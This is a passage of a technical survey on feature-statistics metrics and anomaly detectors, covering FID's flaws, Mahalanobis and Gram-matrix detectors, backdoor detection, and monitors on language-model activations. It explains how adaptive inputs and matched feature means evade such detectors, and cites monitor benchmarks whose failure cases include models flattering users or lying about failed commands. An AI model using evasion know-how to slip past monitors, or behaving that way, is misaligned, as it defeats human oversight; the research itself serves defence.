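| Portraits | 5.30 | 1.78 | 66.4% | 37.0% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | 63.0% | 41.8% | 9.4% | 10.7% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | 62.7% | 33.1% | 10.0% | 5.4% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | 72.3% | 38.5% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | 42.2% | 17.1% | 5.8% | 4.9% |

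Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw no clear improvement in random samples of the selected images, although a 60% reduction in FID from a new generator should have been obvious at a glance. The portraits with the largest weights and those with the smallest contained realistic and visibly flawed pictures in about equal proportions. They judged the images themselves rather than running a formal study with independent raters, but the small changes in the CLIP and SwAV scores support their judgement. ResNet-50 had learned the same ImageNet categories as Inception-v3, which would explain why its score fell much further than those two.

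In another comparison, the CLIP version of the score fell by about 40%, and the researchers did see an improvement, so CLIP's features don't seem to be simply insensitive.

The selection also lowered a score that depends on more than mean and covariance. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues kept the Inception features but replaced the Fréchet distance with MMD and a Gaussian kernel, and the score fell by 86.6% to 95.4%. A wide Gaussian kernel gives high-order moments very little weight, but they tried seven widths and saw similar behaviour. The selection therefore seems to have brought the whole distribution of Inception features closer to that of real images, and the problem was that those features have little to do with the quality people see.

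They also matched only which categories Inception-v3 ranked highest for each image. FID fell steeply when they used just the top few categories per image, and much less when they used categories from the middle of the ranking.

The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN, a generator trained using a network that had already learned ImageNet categories, achieved about the same FID as StyleGAN2 on portraits, but its faces were much more distorted. The Fréchet distance with CLIP features correctly rated StyleGAN2 as better. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that information about ImageNet categories leaked into the generator during training.

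### A replacement based on CLIP and a kernel

Jayasumana and colleagues propose CMMD, which changes both the features and the distance used in FID. It takes features from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, and compares them using MMD with a Gaussian kernel. In their tests, FID estimates became reliable only above 20,000 images, while CMMD was steady even for small sets.

They tested both scores on Muse, a program that generates pictures from text in repeated rounds of refinement. One version ran all the rounds and the other stopped early, which made its pictures worse. For each of 1,633 prompts, three people judged the pair of pictures from the two versions.

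| | Full version | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by most raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID (lower is better) | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 |

FID gave a better score to the version that people overwhelmingly rejected. So did KID, the Kernel Inception Distance, which uses the same features as FID but compares moments up to third order. This suggests that the features are the problem, though KID could also have missed a difference in still higher moments. The main comparison doesn't include CLIP features with the Fréchet distance, or Inception features with a Gaussian kernel, so it can't show which of CMMD's two changes made its scores match people's judgments.

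Another test damaged Muse's pictures by converting each one into a grid of codes, replacing a fifth of the codes at random and converting the grid back into a picture. The damage is plain to see, but FID improved, falling from 21.40 to 18.02. CMMD correctly worsened, rising from 0.721 to 1.190.

### Use and reputation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers know about these problems but mostly still use FID. *M3-Score* (2026) reports that it is still the most common metric for synthetic medical images, and *Automated Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation for Underwater Litter Detection* (2026) uses it with KID to judge the realism of underwater scenes. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) reports both FID and CMMD. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) describes automatic scores as indispensable where human studies are impractical, but criticizes researchers for often using FID without examining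 its limitations.

Proposed replacements tend to address either the statistic or the features. *MIND* (2026) changes the statistic. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that the problem lies in the features, because recognition networks learn to ignore changes in texture and sharpness that people notice, and that switching to CLIP doesn't fix this. CLIP also may not suit medical scans because it was trained on natural images, as *M3-Score* points out.

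Some researchers now train generators to lower the Fréchet distance itself, as in *AdvFD* (2026). Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind FreeCam, took this furthest in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*. A training step can process only about a thousand images, too few to estimate the covariance well, so they keep running averages of the moments over many steps. Their best generators reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet, where real photographs held out from training score 1.68. By this measure, the generated pictures are closer to the training photographs than other real photographs are.

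People shown pairs of pictures still preferred real photographs to images from the best generator tested. Yang and colleagues also trained copies of one small generator to lower the Fréchet distance in different networks' features. The table compares two of the copies, using CLIP as a check because none of the copies was trained on its features. The CLIP column gives each image set's Fréchet distance divided by that of real photographs.

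| Images | FID | Distance with CLIP features, relative to real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 3.31 | 23.30 |
| Trained with Inception features | 0.81 | 21.07 |
| Trained with SigLIP 2 features | 7.71 | 10.84 |
| Real photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |

SigLIP 2, like CLIP, learned from captioned images. The copy trained with SigLIP 2 features produced objects with better structure, even though its FID was more than nine times that of the copy trained with Inception features. All these distances use only the mean and covariance, so they disagree because their features differ.

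FID still detects serious damage. Heusel and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise, blur, black rectangles and swirling distortion to photographs of celebrities, and replaced some of the photographs with unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose with every kind of damage, while the older Inception Score sometimes stayed flat or improved. FID's rise with blur suggests that Inception features are at least somewhat sensitive to sharpness. When Yang and colleagues limited a generator designed for many steps to just one, it produced senseless images with an FID of 292.

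Kynkäänniemi and colleagues find FID dependable for following a single training run, and find that large values quite reliably indicate failed training. Their impression, based partly on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generators, is that lower values after small adjustments to the same generator also usually mean better pictures. They trust FID less for comparing generators with different designs or training methods, because one may reproduce accessories that belong to ImageNet classes better without making better pictures.

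Chen's tests suggest which kinds of change FID can rank by severity. Chen altered sets of 200 real feature vectors, mildly or severely, and checked how often FID gave the severe change a worse score. It did so in 98% to 100% of cases when the change shifted the mean, altered the correlations or moved vectors outside their normal range. When Chen restored the mean and covariance after each change, the rate was 45% to 55%, no better than guessing. When the set lost variety, it was 27%. Losing variety changes the covariance, so it should affect FID, but with few samples the estimation error can outweigh the change. Even with 2,500 vectors in each set, shrinking their spread by 10% slightly improved the score, from 19.50 to 19.43.

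## Detectors that measure distance from normal features

FID compares two sets of images, but a factory inspection system has to judge parts one at a time. A detector can do this by storing the mean and covariance of normal features, then measuring how far each new image's features lie from the mean, scaled by the covariance. An anomaly can pass even if it differs a lot from the mean in directions where normal features vary widely, but it can differ only slightly in directions where they barely vary.

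### The Mahalanobis distance

The detector works as follows:

1. Run normal inputs through a network and record one feature vector for each.
2. Compute the mean m and the covariance matrix C of these vectors.
3. Score a new input x by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, d(x) = √((x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m)).
4. Flag the input if its score is above a threshold. The threshold should keep the false-positive rate, the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged, at a chosen level such as 5%.

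With a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several features, it also depends on how they vary together. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.98, so they nearly always rise and fall together. In one new input both features equal 2, and in another they equal 0.5 and −0.5.

The second input is much closer to the mean in ordinary distance (0.71 compared with 2.83), and neither of its values is unusual for that feature. But the variance is 1.98 in the direction where the features move together and only 0.02 in the direction where they move apart. The Mahalanobis distances are therefore

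- (2, 2): √(8 / 1.98) = 2.0
- (0.5, −0.5): √(0.5 / 0.02) = 5.0

If the features are Gaussian, 5% of normal inputs score above 2.45. A detector with that threshold passes the first input and flags the second.

The figure of 2.45 comes from the chi-squared distribution, which the squared distance follows when the features are Gaussian with a known mean and covariance. This distribution gives a threshold for any desired false-positive rate. Real features are not Gaussian, and their true mean and covariance are unknown, so it is safer to score normal inputs that were not used in the fit and set the threshold so that the chosen share of them exceeds it. Inputs used in the fit are unsuitable because the mean and covariance were fitted to them, which makes their scores too low.

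Estimating the covariance is harder than estimating the mean. With fewer inputs than features, the measured variance is zero in some directions and the matrix C has no inverse. A common remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the measured covariance with the covariance of uncorrelated, equally variable features. In the example above, 10% shrinkage raises the smaller variance from 0.02 to 0.118 and lowers the score of (0.5, −0.5) from 5.0 to 2.1. Shrinkage makes the detector more stable but less sensitive to small deviations in unusual directions.

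### Industrial defects

Those unusual directions are very useful for finding defects. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to MVTec AD, a public set of photographs of 15 kinds of objects and surfaces, some with defects. They used EfficientNet-B4, a classification network trained on ImageNet, without retraining it. At each of nine levels, they averaged every channel over the whole picture to get one vector per picture, then fitted a mean and covariance to the vectors from normal items only. They added up each picture's distances from all nine levels.

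The best version averaged an AUROC of 95.8% over the 15 kinds, where guessing would give 50%. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 85.5%, and the best network trained on labelled defects reached 96.3%.

Rippel and colleagues also tried simpler distances that ignore some of the second moments. The table shows the AUROC for the network's seventh level, which worked best, and for all nine levels together.

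| Distance from the normal mean | Level 7 | All levels |
|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | 82.9% | 75.3% |
| Each feature scaled by its own standard deviation | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Scaled by the full covariance (Mahalanobis) | 96.7% | 94.8% |

Scaling each feature separately helped only a little. Most of the improvement came from using the covariances between features, as it did for the input (0.5, −0.5).

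To find out which directions mattered, they split the features into principal components. These are uncorrelated combinations of the original features, ordered by how much they vary across normal pictures. They then computed the Mahalanobis distance using only some of the components.

| Components kept | Level 7 | All levels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96.7% | 94.8% |
| The most variable, with 95% of the variance | 87.1% | 82.2% |
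| The most variable, with 99% of the variance | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| The least variable, with 1% of the variance | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| The least variable, with 0.01% of the variance | 89.6% | 94.0% |

The components that hold just 1% of the variance detected defects about as well as all the components together. The headline figure of 95.8% also comes from a detector that kept only these components. At level 7, the components in the last row average about 16 of the 272, yet they detected defects better than those that hold 95% of the variance.

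Rippel and colleagues explain this by noting that normal pictures rarely contain the combinations of features that hardly vary among them. A defect can produce such a combination. A network trained on ImageNet has learned to respond to it, but one trained only on pictures of normal items would have had no reason to.

This makes rough moment matching a poor way to hide a defect from such a detector. If someone edits a picture of a scratched part so that its features look normal only in the directions that account for 99% of the variance, and leaves the remaining directions unchanged, a detector that uses only the remaining directions gives the picture the same score as before. Giving each feature a normal value without regard to the others has the same weakness. The style transfer programs described earlier produced pictures that matched their target statistics only approximately, which may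 not be good enough where the normal variance is close to zero.

An exact match would hide an object from this detector, and only the means would have to match, not the variances or covariances. The detector averages every channel over the picture, so an object that fills 5% of the positions moves the picture's vector by only 5% of the difference between the object's mean features and the background's. If the two means are equal in every channel, the vector doesn't move at all. Averaging also dilutes small defects that nobody is trying to hide, and Rippel and colleagues suggest that better ways of combining positions could help detect them.

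They had less success setting the threshold by formula. They added altered copies of the normal pictures to the training sets, because without them the false-positive rate at one setting was 99.8%. The table shows the results at level 7 for EfficientNet-B4 and the smaller EfficientNet-B0.

| Intended false-positive rate | Actual rate, B0 | Actual rate, B4 |
|---|---|---|
| 31.7% | 30.4% | 66.1% |
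| 4.6% | 19.3% | 56.0% |
| 0.3% | 13.5% | 44.7% |

B4 ranks defective items above normal ones more reliably than B0 does, but a factory using B4 with the formula would reject almost half its good parts. Rippel and colleagues blame the shortage of training pictures, which matters more for a network with more features. AUROC doesn't reveal the problem because it measures only how well items are ranked and doesn't use a threshold.

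### Detecting anomalies from means

*Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that stores only the mean of each feature channel. It averages each channel over all positions of the new images and subtracts the average for the training data. Many networks already contain the training averages, because batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales each channel, keeps a running record of them.

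In the simplest version, the score is the average size of these differences. With batches of four images, this score separated CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles from SVHN's house numbers with an AUROC of 99.9%. For single images, Dong and colleagues trained a small classifier on the list of differences, using examples of both normal and anomalous images. It also detected types of anomalies absent from its training data. With ResNet-34 features, a classifier trained to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different categories, scored between 98.5% and 99.2% on four other datasets.

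House numbers were easy to detect from the first five layers. Separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 is harder because both contain everyday objects, and each additional layer improved the separation. An image that matched the normal means only in the early layers might therefore seem normal in colour and texture, but a detector could still identify it from its deeper features.

Dong and colleagues also tried variances. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, means alone scored 95.4%, variances alone 95.3%, and both together 95.6%. Second moments were essential in the industrial results, but those experiments used them differently. In Dong's test, the variances are extra measurements of the new image. Rippel's covariance describes how the averages vary from one normal picture to another, and the detector uses it to weight each difference. Dong's small classifier learns its own weights from examples of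 anomalies, so it doesn't need a stored covariance. Where no real anomalies were available, Dong and colleagues trained it on normal images with shuffled pixels and report that it still did better than competing methods.

An image whose channel means all equal the stored ones gives this detector nothing but zeros, whatever the image shows.

### Heavily distorted images

None of these tests involved inputs designed to pass the detector. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) compared results with and without such inputs. In an ordinary adversarial example, a change too small to notice makes a network give the wrong answer. Borji studied the reverse, in which a large, obvious distortion leaves the network's correct answer unchanged. A picture of a truck may look like coloured noise, but the network still classifies it as a truck with almost complete confidence.

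The main experiments used CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18. Detectors that rely on the network's confidence flagged none of the distorted images, because the network was confident about them. At a false-positive rate of 5%, measured on held-out images, a Mahalanobis detector on the last hidden layer flagged all of the distorted images. It flagged only 70% of SVHN images, which come from a different dataset.

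Borji then ran an adaptive evaluation, testing the detector on inputs made with the knowledge that it was in use. Detection fell from 100% to 0%. The distortions were as large as before, and the network kept its original answer for at least 99% of the images. A second detector, fitted to different normal images, also flagged none of the images, so the result did not depend on knowing the detector's exact mean and covariance.

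The other designs also failed. The table shows the share of images that each detector flagged. The last two columns cover images made to evade one detector and images made to evade detectors at two layers, respectively.

| Detector | Normal images | Distorted, not adaptive | Adaptive, one detector | Adaptive, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer, one shared covariance | 4% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
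| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer, a covariance for each class | 4% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Mahalanobis, earlier layer | 5% | 100% | 22% | 0% |
| Angle to the nearest normal feature vectors | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The detector on the earlier layer still worked to some extent when the images were made to evade only the detector on the last hidden layer. It stopped working when the images were made to evade both detectors. The angle-based method never worked on these images.

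The detector with a separate covariance for each class caught none of the adaptive images when its threshold was set on held-out images. It had first appeared to be an exception because it flagged every adaptive image, but that threshold was set on the same images used to estimate the covariances, and the detector also flagged 77% of new normal images. Each of the ten covariances was estimated from only a tenth of the data, which probably made the overfitting worse.

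A distance threshold can fail completely because a single input needs only a low score to pass and has no covariance to match. The detector also accepts vectors that are closer to the mean than normal inputs are. With 272 Gaussian features, normal inputs score about 16.5 on average and almost none score below 14, but an input with exactly average features scores 0 and passes. A lower limit on the score would catch that input, but not an anomaly whose score is in the normal range.

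Other systems also recognised fewer of the distorted images. VGG-11, which Borji trained independently, recognised 93% of the original images and 48.5% of the most distorted ones. CLIP recognised 24% of the most distorted images, and a network trained only on edge outlines recognised 10.5%, about the same as guessing. These distorted images were not made to evade the detector, and their distortion was somewhat larger than in the adaptive test, so it is uncertain how recognisable the adaptive images are.

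Random noise of the same overall size reduced VGG-11's accuracy further, to 14.5%, so the distortions left some information about the object intact. The distortions made VGG-11 disagree with ResNet-18 on about half the images, so disagreement between two networks might reveal some distorted images that the distance detector misses, unless someone made the images with both networks in mind.

In a pilot study, five people recognised 85% of the undistorted images and 8% of the most distorted ones, but the second figure comes from only one correct answer in 12 judgements. Borji describes the pilot as supporting evidence for the gap between people and the network, not as a full study.

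The 100% detection rate doesn't hold for every network either. On distorted images made for a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector flagged at most 50% even without adaptation. It again flagged about 100% with a ResNet-152 on larger photographs, but these covered just ten ImageNet categories. The comparison of detector designs used only CIFAR-10 and one network, so a different design could still do better. The results do establish that a perfect score on inputs made without regard to the detector is very weak evidence that it will catch inputs made to pass it.

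### Tests on batches of inputs

An anomaly that passes on its own may still be detectable as part of a group. A two-sample test asks whether a batch of new inputs could have come from the same distribution as a reference set. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, use such tests to detect ordinary adversarial examples. They set the threshold by permutation:

1. Compute a statistic that measures how much the batch differs from the reference set.
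2. Pool the two sets, divide the pool at random into sets of the original sizes, and compute the statistic again. Repeat this many times.
3. Flag the batch if its statistic exceeds 95% of the values from the random divisions.

If the batch is normal, a random division is statistically equivalent to the original one, so the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. This guarantee applies to each batch as a whole and, unlike the formula that failed on industrial parts, doesn't require Gaussian features.

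Earlier tests of this kind mostly used maximum mean discrepancy. With a Gaussian kernel, it can in principle detect any difference between distributions, but Zhou and colleagues found it insensitive to differences in spread when the batch was small. The features of their adversarial examples were clearly more spread out than those of normal examples, yet the discrepancy values of the two groups largely overlapped. A test based on maximum mean discrepancy detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images but only 59% of batches of 20.

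They propose two statistics that measure second moments more directly. The first, variance discrepancy, compares the spread of the reference set with that of the batch. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread is 1 minus the average similarity between different members of a set. If the average similarity is 0.8 in the reference set and 0.6 in the batch, the spreads are 0.2 and 0.4, and the statistic is the squared difference, 0.04.

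This statistic also misses batches with normal spread and the wrong mean, because moving every feature vector by the same amount doesn't change the similarities within the batch. A test can include maximum mean discrepancy to catch such batches, although Zhou and colleagues found that adding statistics doesn't always improve detection.

The second statistic measures how each input responds to noise. The detector adds small random noise to each image several times and computes the covariance of the resulting features. It then compares these covariance matrices between the batch and the reference set. Adversarial examples tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes, where small changes in the image can have unusual effects on the features. The image's original feature vector does not contain this information, so matching that vector to normal ones does not guarantee a normal response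 to noise.

The full method, also called USAD, combines the two statistics and allows for their correlation. The table shows the share of adversarial batches that each test detected on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The adaptive columns are for images made to fool the network while keeping the statistic in question small.

| Test | Not adaptive, 10 images | Adaptive, 10 images | Adaptive, 20 images | Adaptive, 50 images |
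|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | 100% | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise | 48.6% | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| USAD | 100% | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

The spread of the features was the best single clue until someone tried to hide it, when it became the worst. The response to noise was initially a weaker clue but was harder to suppress. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an image can't easily be stable under noise and still fool the network.

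Detection also improved with batch size in every adaptive test. Adaptation made the spread nearly but not exactly normal. A larger batch makes such a small mismatch easier to distinguish from chance, but would not help if the spread matched exactly.

USAD did much better under adaptive evaluation than the distance detectors in Borji's experiments, but the two results aren't directly comparable. They involve different kinds of altered images, and a batch test uses more evidence than a detector that examines one image. The researchers who built USAD also designed its adaptive test, and a stronger one might succeed against it.

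A batch test also has to wait for a batch to accumulate, and a flagged batch may contain mostly normal inputs. In batches of 50 with only 10 adversarial images, USAD's detection rate was 35%, compared with 78% for variance discrepancy alone. USAD, the combination, resists adaptation better but is worse at finding a few adversarial images among many normal ones. The test can also flag harmless changes in the data, because it checks only whether two distributions are equal.

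### Language-model activations

Researchers have applied the same distance to the internal features of language models, usually called activations, to detect when a model is doing something unusual even if its answer looks plausible. An early example, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), measured the distance on the outputs of small classifiers attached to each layer.

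That paper also introduced "quirky" models, which researchers train to answer correctly in one context and to follow a faulty rule in another.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used such models for a broader test. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer properly when a prompt contained one of 16 names and to use the faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. They fitted the mean and covariance to easy questions with names from the first group. They then tested whether the detector could identify the faulty mode on hard questions with names that were not in the fitting data.

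The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 81.6% on Mistral and 74.1% on Llama, but results varied widely between tasks. On addition, the distance at the best layer separated the two modes perfectly in both models. On judging whether a text was positive or negative, all the detectors tried averaged 49% for Mistral and 53% for Llama, no better than guessing. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked for every model and task.

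The detectors' success depended heavily on how far apart the mean activations of the two modes were. Johnston and colleagues measured this as the squared distance between the means divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. An anomaly can therefore have nearly the same mean as its surroundings, and escape detection, even if no one deliberately matched the means.

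Looking at many inputs together helped here too. One method rescales a collection of unlabelled test activations by the normal covariance and looks for directions in which they vary more than normal activations do. It reached 93.6% on Mistral and 79.1% on Llama.

Other researchers use the distance to look for harmful conversations. In *Trust The Typical*, it separates safe prompts from toxic ones far better than a distance that ignores covariance.

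 *Trust The Typical* (2026) treats anything unlike a reference collection of safe prompts as potentially harmful, so it needs no examples of harm.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) combined the Mahalanobis distance with a guard model, a classifier that judges whether a conversation is safe. They kept seven kinds of failure out of the guard model's training data, including extreme flattery and lying about failed software commands. At a low false-positive rate on familiar safe conversations, the guard model alone caught 39% of the failures on average. Adding the distance and a measure of how unpredictable the text was raised this to 45%. This was a larger gain than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters, but the combination still missed more than half the failures. Monitors like these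 can also be evaded, so they are better suited to supporting other safeguards than to replacing them.

Unfamiliar conversations are often harmless, but distance from normal activations doesn't distinguish them from harmful ones. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports near-perfect detection of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules, with a Mahalanobis detector fitted only to harmless inputs. But another detector trained only on harmless inputs became much less accurate when the test included harmless inputs of a new kind. Feng and colleagues include 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili to test for such false alarms. They suggest adding unusual but harmless conversations to the training data so that the detector no longer treats them as anomalies.

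## Detectors that read correlations between channels

The detectors in the previous section mostly reduce an image to one average per channel, so they can miss an anomaly whose averages are normal. But an image has a feature vector at every position, and a detector can also check how the channels vary together across those positions. To avoid detection, the anomaly would then have to match those correlations as well as the means.

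### Gram matrices of normal images

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) checks whether an image's features fit the class that a network assigns to it. If the network labels an image "dog" but its features are unlike those of dog images, the image probably doesn't show a dog. The method computes a Gram matrix, a table of the average product of each pair of channels, at every layer of an ordinary trained classifier.

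They also raise the features to a power before multiplying them. At order p, the entry for channels i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = (Σₖ xᵢₖᵖ · xⱼₖᵖ)^(1/p)

where k runs over positions and p goes from 1 to 10. Order 1 is the usual Gram matrix without the factor 1/n, order 2 uses fourth moments, and order 10 uses twentieth moments. The root keeps the orders on a similar scale.

Higher powers give more weight to strong responses. Suppose a channel equals 1 at 90 positions and 3 at ten. The squares add up to 90 for each group, so weak and strong responses count equally at order 1. The fourth powers add up to 90 and 810, so the strong responses supply 90% of the total at order 2. Sastry and Oore introduced the powers because their detector was missing anomalies whose many tiny responses produced unremarkable values at order 1.

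The powers can also separate images that have the same ordinary Gram matrix. In the example from the first section, a channel that always equals 0.707 has the same Gram entry as one that is half 0 and half 1. At order 2, the average fourth power is 0.25 for the first channel and 0.5 for the second.

The detector works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and group them by predicted class.
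2. For each class, record the lowest and highest value of every entry, at every layer and order.
3. Compare a new image's entries with the ranges for its predicted class. An entry inside its range scores 0. An entry outside scores its distance from the nearer limit, divided by that limit. With a range of 2 to 5, a value of 6 scores 0.2 and a value of 1 scores 0.5.
4. Add up the scores in each layer, divide by that layer's average total for normal held-out images, and add up the layers.
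5. Flag the image if the result is higher than for 95% of normal images.

This method requires no examples of anomalies. Sastry and Oore tested it on 24 combinations of network, normal dataset and anomalous dataset. It beat the earlier methods on 15, roughly tied on six and came second on three. The strongest rival, a Mahalanobis detector, had an advantage because its designers tuned it on samples of the same anomalies used to test it. The table shows the share of anomalies that each method flagged at a false-positive rate of 5%, using ResNet features. The confidence method flags images for which the network's confidence is low.

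| Normal images | Anomalies | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Gram matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 50.5% | 87.8% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | small ImageNet pictures | 20.4% | 90.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.3% | 91.9% | 80.8% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 98.4% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 33.3% | 41.6% | 32.9% |

The last row, which is not one of the 24 combinations, shows the main weakness. When the anomalies were everyday objects much like the normal ones, the Gram matrices worked no better than the network's confidence. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, they caught only 12% of the anomalies, compared with 5% for flagging images at random. Early layers were much more useful than deep ones in the main tests. Since early layers respond largely to colour and fine texture, the detector probably relies on differences in appearance that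 don't exist between two sets of everyday photographs.

It is also unclear how much the correlations contribute. Sastry and Oore repeated the tests using only the diagonal of each Gram matrix, which multiplies each channel only by itself. Excluding the two hard CIFAR pairings, the diagonal flagged 95.4% of anomalies on average and the full matrix 95.7%. The correlations helped more when the detector scored each entry by its distance from the normal mean instead of using a range, with averages of 86.6% for the diagonal and 89.9% for the full matrix.

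Covariances helped Rippel and colleagues much more in detecting industrial defects, but their detector uses covariances to weight deviations. Sastry and Oore's detector instead checks each Gram entry separately against a fairly wide range.

None of these tests used images designed to evade the detector. The texture synthesis method of Gatys and colleagues already produces images that match a photograph's Gram matrices but not its layout. A scrambled image of a dog made this way could score close to zero at order 1 if the network still classified it as a dog, in which case only the higher orders could detect it.

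### Backdoors and the top direction of the covariance

Someone who tampers with a model's training data can plant a backdoor, a rule that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor. For example, in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added pictures of aeroplanes to CIFAR-10, each with one pixel changed and labelled "bird". Across the 16 runs in their main results, which used various triggers and classes, the trained networks gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.9% of triggered test images.

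The tampered images are anomalies among the genuine images with the same label. Tran and colleagues look for them like this:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the feature vectors of its training images and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction in which these vectors vary most, known as the top direction of the covariance.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
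5. Remove the images with the highest scores, then train a new network on the rest. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest plausible number of tampered images.

This works because of the mixing rule from the first section. If a share ε of the images is tampered with and d is the difference between the mean features of tampered and clean images, the covariance of the whole class contains the term ε(1 − ε)ddᵀ. When d is large, this term dominates and the top direction lies close to d. In one run, adding tampered cars to the cat class raised the largest singular value, which measures the spread along the top direction, from 1,017 to 1,884. The length of the mean vector hardly changed, from 89.4 to 89.7.

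Tran and colleagues call this trace a spectral signature. Their procedure removed every tampered image in nine of the 16 runs. In the worst run it missed 57 of 250, but the retrained network gave the attacker's label to only 2.0% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for a network that had never seen tampered data. The procedure failed on raw pixels. Training makes the trigger stand out in the features because the trigger predicts the label well.

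Although it uses the covariance, the procedure really detects a difference in means. Tran and colleagues prove that it separates the two groups if

‖d‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. For a tampered share of 5%, the means have to be about 11 standard deviations apart. They did not try to make the constant as small as possible, so smaller gaps may be enough in practice. But if the means are equal, the extra term vanishes. The procedure would still remove its quota of images, and all of them could be genuine.

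Spectral signatures remain in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) includes them as one component of its defence for federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model without pooling their data. This component flags examples that lie unusually far along the top direction.

### Beatrix

Early backdoors used the same trigger in every image, which added the same features each time and so shifted the mean of the tampered group. Newer ones, called dynamic backdoors, give each image its own trigger, which usually has no effect on other images. The network still has to assign all these images to the target class, so their deep features end up close to those of that class. The remaining differences vary from image to image and can largely cancel in the average, though they may still change which features occur together.

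For example, suppose features a and b are each +1 or −1 equally often. In normal images of a class they always have the same sign, and in triggered images they always have opposite signs. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, so neither statistic distinguishes the groups. The covariance does, because it is 1 in the normal group and −1 in the triggered group. The product ab is +1 for every normal image and −1 for every triggered one, so a detector that computes it can identify a single triggered image from its features alone.

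*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector built on this idea. Beatrix computes Gram matrices of several orders using Sastry and Oore's formula, but at a single layer.

Beatrix needs a small set of trusted images, normally 30 per class. From these it computes each Gram entry's median and median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from the median. The normal range for an entry is within 10 MADs of its median. The score of an entry outside this range is its relative distance from the nearer limit, and the image's score is the average over all entries. Ma and colleagues set the threshold by repeatedly holding out some of the trusted images and scoring them against the others.

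Beatrix uses the median and MAD in case a few of the trusted images are themselves tampered. Suppose an entry has the values 4, 5, 5, 6 and 20, where the 20 comes from a tampered image. The median is 5 and the MAD is 1, so the range is −5 to 15 and the 20 still counts as abnormal. A range from the lowest to the highest value would include the 20. In the paper's tests, Beatrix still worked with up to five tampered images among the 30.

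Beatrix can also look for an infected class once it has collected many inputs. It uses the inputs' scores to split each class into a normal group and a suspicious group, then compares the two groups using a version of maximum mean discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel. A class with a far larger discrepancy than the others is probably the backdoor's target.

Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix on four datasets: CIFAR-10, traffic signs (GTSRB), faces (VGGFace) and 100 ImageNet categories. The dynamic triggers worked on at least 98.5% of images, and Beatrix scored the infected classes much higher than the clean ones on all four.

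They then compared Beatrix with other detectors on two of these datasets. SCAn assumes that normal and triggered features have different means but the same covariance. Activation clustering splits each class's features into two clusters and flags the class if the clusters are well separated. The table shows each method's F1 score, which is high only if the method finds most infected classes and raises few false alarms.

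| Detector | Traffic signs, shared trigger | Traffic signs, dynamic | CIFAR-10, shared trigger | CIFAR-10, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 92.5% | 11.1% | 79.1% | 42.1% |
| SCAn | 96.2% | 36.9% | 91.4% | 47.1% |
| Beatrix | 96.8% | 91.1% | 92.7% | 90.9% |

With a shared trigger, SCAn was almost as good as Beatrix, so going beyond means added little. With dynamic triggers, Beatrix was far better. In the traffic-sign test, which had 43 infected classes and 1,806 clean ones, the published rates imply that Beatrix found 41 of the infected classes and raised six false alarms, while SCAn found 19 and raised 41 false alarms.

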